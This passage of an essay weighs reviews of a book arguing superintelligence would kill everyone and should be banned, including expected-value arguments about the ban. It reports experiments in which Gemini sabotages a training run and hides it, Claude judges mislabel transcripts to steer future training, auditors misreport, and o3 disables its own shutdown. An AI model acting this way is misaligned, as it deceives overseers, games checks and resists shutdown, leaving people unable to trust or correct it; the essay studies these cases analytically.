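| The Argument | Very important, not very good | Real if anyone succeeds in building superintelligence | Supports prohibiting superintelligence, doubts the world will act without proof |
| Kraus | Ambitious, with persuasive prose | Uncertain, but even a small chance is arguably too high | No verdict; milder measures could help |
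| Ball | Bad | Possible, but poorly argued | Could start a nuclear war |
| McLauchlan | No clear verdict | Worth taking seriously | Unlikely to happen; no verdict on its merits |
| Watkins | Not serious | Cannot tell | Silent |

None of the six argues that governments should adopt the ban as the book describes it. Piper comes closest, but she would prohibit superintelligence without committing to the book's limits on chips and research. Ball argues most directly that the ban would do harm, but none of the six estimates whether that harm would exceed the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

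## Skeptics who reject the danger and the ban together

Kraus and Ball doubted parts of the book's case but allowed that AI might kill everyone. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the American libertarian magazine Reason, rejects the danger as well as the ban. Andrew Miller (2025), who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the book never establishes a premise on which the danger depends. By contrast, *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*, by the socialist group Workers Power, calls the book's case "compelling" and rejects only the proposed treaty.

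If superintelligence would be harmless, there is no reason to ban it. A ban might also cost too much or give governments too much power, and those objections could hold even if the danger were real. Reason's short review makes both kinds of argument.

### Prediction without steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. Reason says this definition assumes what the book needs to prove, because it makes any sufficiently intelligent system an agent that shapes the world. Economists can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear it. Reason calls language models "prediction without steering" because they predict the next element in a sequence.

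*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the book's online supplement, does treat prediction as a separate kind of work and explains how to score it on its own. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* answers Reason's objection. It argues that an AI needs to steer its own attention to predict a complicated world well, and that good predictors often act on the world, as scientists do when they run experiments. Reason replies that a weather model able to run experiments would be more accurate but still couldn't control the weather. That is a fair reply, but Yudkowsky and Soares also say the point is moot, because companies now train AIs to complete tasks as well as to predict.

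Reason acknowledges that companies build agents from language models, but claims that the parts that set goals, plan and execute use traditional techniques engineers can interpret. If so, engineers could inspect the dangerous part of an AI and rewrite it.

An experiment by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, reported in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), counts against this. They put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a simulated research project at Google DeepMind. The history they wrote for it included its own objections to a planned training run, which its managers had overruled. The run would load any file left in a certain cache without checking it, so Gemini put a file of zeros there to make the run change nothing, then reported success. Gemini interfered in 19 of 20 runs of the scenario and hid what it had done in 11 of those.

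The trained model produced the plan without planning code from an engineer, although the researchers supplied the objection and Gemini's output in 12 of the runs mentioned that it might be in a test.

Reason's other argument is that people can safely use complex systems they don't understand. Markets predict scarcity, steer resources, and have made people richer, though nobody fully understands or controls them. Farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry.

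But farmers could plant again after a failed harvest, whereas according to step 2, nobody could try again after a failed superintelligence. Markets mostly serve people because people do the buying and selling, so it doesn't follow that an AI with its own aims would serve people too.

Reason is more persuasive about the limits of prediction. It says that some systems are impossible to predict both accurately and efficiently, however intelligent the predictor, and that a superintelligence would have to act among markets, societies and ecosystems that react to it. These are grounds to doubt that a plan as long as Sable's would work. But an AI would only need to predict better than its opponents. People have driven many species to extinction without being able to forecast ecosystems in detail. And if complex systems are as unpredictable as Reason says, nobody can be sure that they would keep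 a superintelligence in check. The argument supports a lower estimate of the danger, but not the confident claim in Reason's title.

### Whether a capable AI must want something

Miller sets out the book's case for halting AI development as a chain of claims: AIs will develop preferences, those preferences won't match human values, the AIs will try to eliminate humanity, they will succeed, and people can't learn by trial and error. He finds many of the book's arguments quite strong, but thinks it "never establishes its premise that a capable AI must come to actually want things".

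The book makes that argument in its third chapter, which by Miller's count has about 2,500 words. The chapter uses the example of a robotaxi that has to drive from city hall to the airport. Engineers could train it to follow a fixed list of turns, but the list would work in only one city. A better system would learn to model the streets of any city and plan its own route. According to Miller, the book says that this adaptability requires the AI to want to arrive.

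Miller sees no reason to think that AI systems want anything. He says that a driverless taxi finds a way round a closed road, and a chess program defends its queen, because their designs produce those outputs from those inputs. A system that wants nothing would not mind being shut down or treat people as obstacles. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025) accepts that a crafty, sentient AI bent on destroying humanity could succeed, but also questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

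*Resources for Chapter 3* says that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The authors don't mean human-style desires or feelings. By this definition a chess program wants to win, and its lack of feelings doesn't help its opponent. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* they add that they expect an AI to be indifferent to humanity, not to hate it.

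This answers the part of Miller's objection about genuine wanting. He also asks why general problem-solving should produce *persistent* goals, which an AI would protect from being changed. A chess program steers well within a game but does nothing to ensure that anyone starts another. For an AI to threaten humanity, its aims would have to extend beyond its current task, or the task would have to be so broad that people got in the way.

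The second possibility doesn't require new desires, because an AI trying to finish a job already has a reason to avoid being switched off first. Workers Power cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model altered scripts to disable its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. This is evidence that an AI can resist shutdown, but it doesn't show that every capable AI will have lasting goals.

Miller says that the catastrophic conclusion fails if any link in the chain breaks, but a link can be unproven and still hold. A reader who gave even odds that capable AIs will have persistent goals, and was 98 per cent sure that everyone would die if they did, would still put the risk at about 49 per cent. Miller's objection defeats the book's claims that catastrophe is certain and that a ban is obviously necessary. To remove the reason for a ban altogether, he would need to show that capable AIs probably won't have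 persistent goals, and he doesn't argue that.

### What Claude did as a judge

When Miller reposted his review in September 2026, he added an opening note saying that Anthropic had published a report suggesting that AIs wanting things "might be starting to happen". In his summary, models graded transcripts favourably about 74 per cent of the time when a bad grade would get the author punished, and 3 per cent of the time when a good grade would get the author punished.

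He means another experiment in the report by Lynch and colleagues, which also contains the Gemini case. Both figures are for one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The "punishment" was using a transcript as a negative example in training, to discourage future models from behaving that way.

The researchers selected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions were to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems, and others were to help with mass surveillance. A second AI judged whether Claude had complied with its operator's instruction. The correct answer was always "non-compliant".

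In the standard version, the researchers told the judge that transcripts labelled non-compliant would serve as negative examples, so answering honestly would train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, they said that transcripts labelled compliant would. They made 90 calls to each model in each version, using the same transcripts. They then repeated the standard version with a stricter definition of compliance, and separately with an option to decline.

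| Version of the task | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 85.6% |
| Reversed | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Standard, with a stricter definition | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Standard, with an option to decline | 16.7% | 4.4% |

In the reversed version, the honest label also protected the refusals, so the low figures don't show on their own whether the judge was being honest or steering. The evidence is the change between versions. Mythos Preview mislabelled 27.8 per cent of calls when the prompt stated no consequence, which suggests that the standard wording raised the rate by almost 58 percentage points.

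Another possible explanation is that AI judges become lenient whenever somebody mentions consequences. *Context Over Content* (2026) found this in three judges. They became more lenient even when told that their verdicts would affect deployment, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. General leniency could explain some of the wrong labels in the standard version, but it can't easily explain why wrong labels became so rare in the reversed version, which also mentioned consequences.

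Some of the judges' written reasoning also fits the idea that they were steering. One judge acknowledged that the literal answer was "non-compliant", described what that label would teach future models, and chose the other label. Lynch and colleagues treat such reasoning with caution because it may not reflect what produced the answer.

The effect also appeared in a longer task, in which AI auditors ran a whole test of another model, wrote a report and labelled the result. With the standard wording, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven of ten and GPT-5.4 in none. None of the three gave a wrong label in the reversed version.

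### What it says about goals

Miller concludes that "these models, at least, are steering by anticipated consequences". He is probably right about the Claude models in this experiment. He calls this steering "not yet a goal" but "a gesture toward one". By the authors' definition, it is already a modest kind of wanting, because the judge adjusts its answer to bring about a result.

It is much less than the argument in the book's third chapter requires. Each judge in the main experiment answered one question in one call. Nobody tested whether a judge would pursue the same result over weeks, gather resources for it or protect it against retraining. The stricter definition also removed most of the wrong labels, although many judges then refused to label anything, which Anthropic's rules permit. This could mean that the preference was weak, or that the first definition let judges count an ethical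 refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes other misbehaviour by today's AIs mostly to a jumble of drives and heuristics that did well in training. Its author doesn't think the misbehaviour reflects coherent misaligned goals. A similar jumble could have produced the mislabelling.

The experiment doesn't show that wanting comes with capability either. GPT-5.5 gave wrong labels in 11.1 per cent of calls in the standard version, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in only 1.1 per cent. Gemini's low rate doesn't show that a model can be very capable without steering, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about things that Claude models care about, and Gemini steered a great deal in the sabotage scenario. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking the companies' models by these results.

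The values the judges protected were not hostile to people. Many readers would also want an AI to refuse to help with mass surveillance. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use AIs to supervise other AIs, because the labels are false even when the judge has good reasons for giving them. Shlegeris, MacAskill and Greenblatt all hope that AIs will help with alignment research, and that work would depend on reports people can trust.

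It's unclear whether Miller has changed his mind about the ban. In his note, he says that he is updating on whether AIs come to want things and that he still has a low opinion of the book's prose, but he doesn't mention the treaty. His review singled out the premise that AIs come to want things as the unproven link, so by his own logic the case for a halt should now look stronger to him. He could still think that the evidence is too thin or that a milder policy would be enough.

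A commenter under the repost thought the Hugging Face attack was a clearer case of AIs wanting something, which was to pass a test. The commenter accepted that someone might be able to build AIs without wants, but said AIs with wants were likely enough that people would need to be very sure before building a superhuman one. This is a better standard for policy than the book's claim that wants are bound to appear.

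### Who should own the laboratories

Workers Power accepts that an AI could develop aims of its own and that people might have only one chance to get alignment right, but objects that the book's solution ignores politics and economics. Companies must keep releasing models to hold their investors' interest, and governments want AI for military and economic rivalry. Workers Power therefore doubts that rulers who keep burning fossil fuels would act on a book about a speculative danger. It says the book's "utopian proposal leads to reactionary and dangerous arguments", and points to the suggestion that countries that sign the ban might attack a country like North Korea.

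Workers Power wants trade unions and the left to investigate AI with campaigners such as MIRI, then draw up an emergency plan. Workers and users would take over AI companies' data centres and laboratories without compensating the owners. Workers Power expects a socialist society to use AI safely because it would plan for people's needs instead of profit.

The profit motive helps explain why companies hurry, and removing it might give researchers more time. But Workers Power also says the book's authors "rightly argue" that alignment is impossible as long as capitalists control AI. The book's argument is about methods, not owners, so it counts against a laboratory run by workers as much as against a joint international project.

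If a treaty between existing governments is utopian, Workers Power's plan is more so. To protect anyone from superintelligence, workers would have to take control in the United States, China and every other country able to build one, before anybody did. They would then still have to decide whether to stop development, and they would need inspectors to check that other countries had stopped too.

Workers Power's disagreement with the authors about campaigning is more practical. It says they want a coalition that leaves aside job losses and surveillance and deals only with extinction, to attract as many people as possible. Workers Power would organise strikes over those other harms now, because workers already feel them. This might bring in people who would never march against a hypothetical machine, but it might also put off conservatives and governments whose support a treaty would need.

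### If the danger is real

Reason describes the ban as "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". It says a militarily enforced ban on research into a technology that already improves health and productivity would put the world on a permanent wartime footing. It also warns that talk of inevitable extinction will concentrate control of AI in governments and established companies.

The authors reply in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that treaties on nuclear arms did not lead to totalitarianism. They agree that the bar for state intervention shouldn't be low, but think that superintelligence easily clears it. The treaty they propose would also stop governments from building superintelligence. They say a ban could be fairly unobtrusive while training depends on huge numbers of chips, but that in ten years,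 if research continues, a consumer laptop might be enough for serious work.

This answer is reasonable for chips but less convincing for research, because Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. In their page on the research ban, they guess that this would deter perhaps 99.9 per cent of people, and they would leave the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. They want the authorities to pursue underground research networks as seriously as they would people who enrich uranium in a garage. They call this a drop in the bucket for state power, which is hard to accept even if few people would ever notice it.

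Without the research ban, though, a later government might have to monitor everyone's laptop. So someone who fears state power but thinks the world may eventually need a ban has some reason to prefer an early one.

Whether these objections hold depends on the size of the risk. Let the world as it is have a value of 1, and extinction a value of 0. Suppose a superintelligence has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and would otherwise make the world *B* times as good. If we ignore the years before it arrives, building it is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* on average. A ban that worked would keep the value at 1.

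If *p* is 20 per cent, building is the better choice when *B* exceeds 1.25, so the lost benefits are a serious objection to a ban. At Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of 98 per cent, *B* would have to exceed 50. Some people expect benefits that large from superintelligence, but Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to build it eventually, so their ban would mostly delay the benefits. A delay is worth accepting to avoid a 98 per cent chance of never having them.

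The same numbers apply to state power. Setting *B* at 1 leaves out the benefits. With a risk of 20 per cent, a ban then does more harm than good if it makes life more than a fifth worse. With a risk of 98 per cent, it would have to destroy more than 98 per cent of everything people value. A lasting global tyranny might do that, but inspections and a law against publishing algorithms wouldn't.

The ban could be worth having even if it was unlikely to work. If it had a 1 per cent chance of removing the danger and otherwise left it unchanged, the chance of survival would rise from 2 per cent to almost 3. On this reckoning, the ban would be worth having even if it made life 30 per cent worse. Objections about the harm the ban would do therefore carry little weight with someone who believes the authors' estimate. Reason is right to demand extraordinary evidence for that estimate, because the estimate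 can justify almost any sacrifice.

Reason's reviewer also worries that the book invites terrorism, and notes that its only warning against violence is a two-sentence footnote saying violence would be ineffective. This worry is about how readers might act on the estimate, and it would remain whether or not governments adopted a ban.

The objection about who controls the technology is the strongest, because it can also be a reason to think the ban would fail. If officials in a powerful state used the monitored chips to build a superintelligence in secret, the ban would have changed who built it without reducing the risk. Reason and Workers Power both distrust the people who would be in charge, though Reason would leave more to private companies and Workers Power would abolish them. The authors promise that governments couldn't build superintelligence either, but that depends on the inspections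 governments allow.

Reason calls for "thoughtful governance" of cybersecurity, misuse and economic disruption. If AIs remain tools without aims of their own, those policies may be enough. If the authors are right about the danger, the policies would leave most of it unaddressed, and Reason would need a different alternative to the ban.
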